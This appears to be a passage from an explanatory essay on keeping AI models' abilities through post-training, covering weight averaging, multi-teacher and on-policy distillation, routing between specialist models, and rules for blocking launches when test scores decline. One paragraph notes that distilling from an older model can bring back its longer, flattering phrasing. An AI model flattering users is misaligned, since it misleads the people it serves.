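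Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try many values of λ and only has to test each result. But as λ falls, the model usually loses some of what the new training was meant to achieve. Lin and colleagues reduced this loss by choosing a separate ratio for each part of the network, and confirmed the benefit on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their tests covered common sense, reading and translation, so we don't know from them whether one ratio would preserve law, fiction and medicine equally well.

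### Many teachers, one student

A developer can also avoid training one model on everything at once. VESSL AI, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reports on its blog that practitioners see a "see-saw effect", in which raising one score lowers another, when they train one model on mathematics, code and instruction-following together. If the developer trains on one subject after another instead, each stage erodes what the model learned before. A third option is to train a specialist model for each subject and then teach a single model to imitate them all, which is a form of distillation.

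Several companies used versions of this for large models in 2026. Nvidia used more than ten teacher models to train Nemotron 3 Ultra in reasoning, code, mathematics and tool use, then repeated the process with updated teachers, according to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, trained one model on their written solutions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book compares this with the approach behind DeepSeek's R1. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialists in different domains and distilled them into one model, according to the primer *Knowledge Distillation*.

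The distillation for Nemotron and V4 was on-policy, meaning that the student writes its own answers and the teachers grade them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, explains that the teacher grades every token, so the student learns which step of a solution went wrong. The grade for a token is

log π_teacher − log π_student

where each π is the probability that model gives to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the grade is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check would give one score for the whole answer. Imitating a teacher's finished answers would show the student good steps, but not how to recover from its own bad ones.

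The same method can restore an ability that training has damaged, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. Training a model on a company's internal documents often makes it worse at following instructions. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that on-policy distillation restored this ability without erasing what the model had learned. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says that the developers of GLM-5, another open model, deal with the same problem between stages of reinforcement learning.

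Other results from 2026 suggest that the method can change one behaviour without much harm to the rest. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an initial experiment in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from its teacher to reason more briefly and maintained its performance. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* reports that a student can outperform a teacher that fine-tuning has damaged.

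According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), Thinking Machines reported that on-policy distillation was 50 to 100 times as efficient as reinforcement learning. That figure leaves out the work of creating the teacher models, and Nemotron used more than ten specialised ones. The post also discusses a paper that found the usual way of grading each token to be brittle on long tasks, which companies increasingly train models to do.

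The student can also pick up habits the developer wanted to remove. Suppose OpenAI used the 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna to restore the accuracy that the shorter, less flattering version lost. The old version would give high grades to accurate statements, but also to its own longer, more flattering phrasing. OpenAI would need to choose prompts where the old answers were better in every way that mattered, or accept that some of the old style would return.

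The companies' use of specialists shows that the approach works well enough for large models, but not how much damage to other abilities it prevents. To measure that, a company would have to train the same starting model with and without specialists, using the same data and computing power, and compare the results in every subject.

### Separate models

None of these methods solves neglect, because neglect happens when developers put their effort elsewhere. A developer can put more work into the neglected subject or offer a separate model for it, as OpenAI does to some extent with GPT-6.1 Terra for writing.

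Someone then has to choose a model for each request. Customers may not know which one suits their task, so a company can use a router, a program that classifies each request and sends it to a model. Suppose a general model scores 70 on both code and prose, while two specialists each score 80 on their own subject and 55 on the other. If the router chooses correctly with probability p, the average score is 80p + 55(1 − p), which exceeds 70 only when p is above 60 per cent. If the specialists score 30 outside their subjects, p must be above 80 per cent.

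Training can damage the router too. In Yuan's experiment, preference training cut a model's accuracy at sorting requests, a router's job, to 64 per cent. At that accuracy, the specialists in the first example would average 71 points, barely better than the general model.

Many requests also need both skills. A programmer may want a bug fixed and then explained to a customer, and passing the work between two models risks losing details. Developers must train, test and host each extra model separately. The assistant's manner may change from one question to the next, and users find it harder to tell whether a bad answer came from a worse model or a wrong choice by the router.

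### When should a decline block a launch?

None of these remedies guarantees that a model keeps every ability, so developers still have to decide which losses to accept in a new version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises testing the final system with human judgements not used in training, hostile prompts, safety tests, and checks of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. Developers could apply a similar rule to each subject, so that a large gain in coding couldn't offset a serious loss in medicine.

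Under such a rule, the company can either block a launch if tests show a decline, or approve it only if tests rule out a decline larger than some limit. The first version favours companies that test little, since small tests rarely detect a decline. It also lets small losses add up. A model that gets two points worse in each of five releases ends up ten points worse, even if no single test detects a change. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one, as well as the previous one, would help to catch this.

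Yuan used the second kind of rule in an experiment, deciding before the main runs to count an ability as preserved only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay within five points of zero. Extracting details from company filings met this standard. Tool use did not, even though its average fall was only 3.5 points, because the interval included falls of more than five.

Meeting this standard takes many test questions. Suppose a company must show that a new version is less than two points worse, and 12 per cent of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the next. If the new version is no worse, the company needs about 1,850 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, at the usual 5 per cent error rate. If it tests 20 subjects this way and the results are independent, a harmless update would pass all of them only about 1 per cent of the time. Raising that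 to 80 per cent would take about 4,600 questions per subject. Expert judges can't mark that many answers for every release, so the company would have to test fewer subjects or accept a looser limit.

A faulty marking program could also block a good model. Partway through Yuan's training, the extraction score fell to 62 per cent because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key said "Item 1". The score was 99 per cent once the marking program accepted both.

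Even with perfect tests, the company would have to decide how much weight to give each subject. Suppose a new version gains ten points in coding and loses eight in writing. A programmer who uses it for code 90 per cent of the time and writing the rest is better off by 8.2 points on average. A novelist with the opposite split is worse off by 6.2. The average across all users would rise if most of them were programmers, but the new version would still be worse for the novelist, whatever weights the company chose.

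Weighting subjects by how often people ask about them gives little weight to rare conversations where a bad answer can do great harm, such as those about self-harm. It can also reinforce the neglect of a subject. If novelists leave because the model's writing got worse, writing makes up a smaller share of requests, and any further decline counts for even less.

Setting a minimum score for each subject avoids some of this. The company then looks for the version with the best average among those that meet every minimum, much as Moskovitz and colleagues replaced fixed weights with targets. But someone still has to choose the minimums, and strict ones could block nearly every update, including ones that most users would welcome. The company could instead release the new version and keep the old one available for people who prefer it, but it would have to pay to run and maintain both.
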